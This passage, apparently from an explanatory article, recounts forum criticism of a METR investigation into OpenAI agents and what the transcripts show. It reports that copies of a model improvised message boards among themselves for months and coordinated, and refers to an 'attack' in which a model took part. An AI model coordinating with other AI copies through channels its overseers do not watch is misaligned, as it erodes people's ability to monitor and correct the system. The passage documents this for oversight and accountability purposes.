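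Readers criticised these terms in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the investigators' post on the forum LessWrong about the report. Several objected to the narrow scope and to using a model that had taken part in the attack to analyse it. One praised the investigators' work but argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out in partial defence that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more data.

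The report already addresses part of this criticism. METR took no payment apart from the free credits, but the investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

One commenter went further and argued that the investigators should have withdrawn because they lacked the transcripts in which the agents began to coordinate. Someone, apparently one of the investigators, replied that root causes were out of scope. The commenter answered that the immediate cause, the text the agents had in front of them when the behaviour began, mattered more.

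The transcripts answer some of that objection. OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages. Two days later, an agent founded the main board, unaware that others had started a smaller one a few hours before. The investigators had this agent's transcript. In its reasoning, the agent noticed that it could leave messages, concluded that its task was impossible, and decided to ask for help. The reasoning does not explain why so many copies of the model were ready to answer, and OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising such boards for at least two months.
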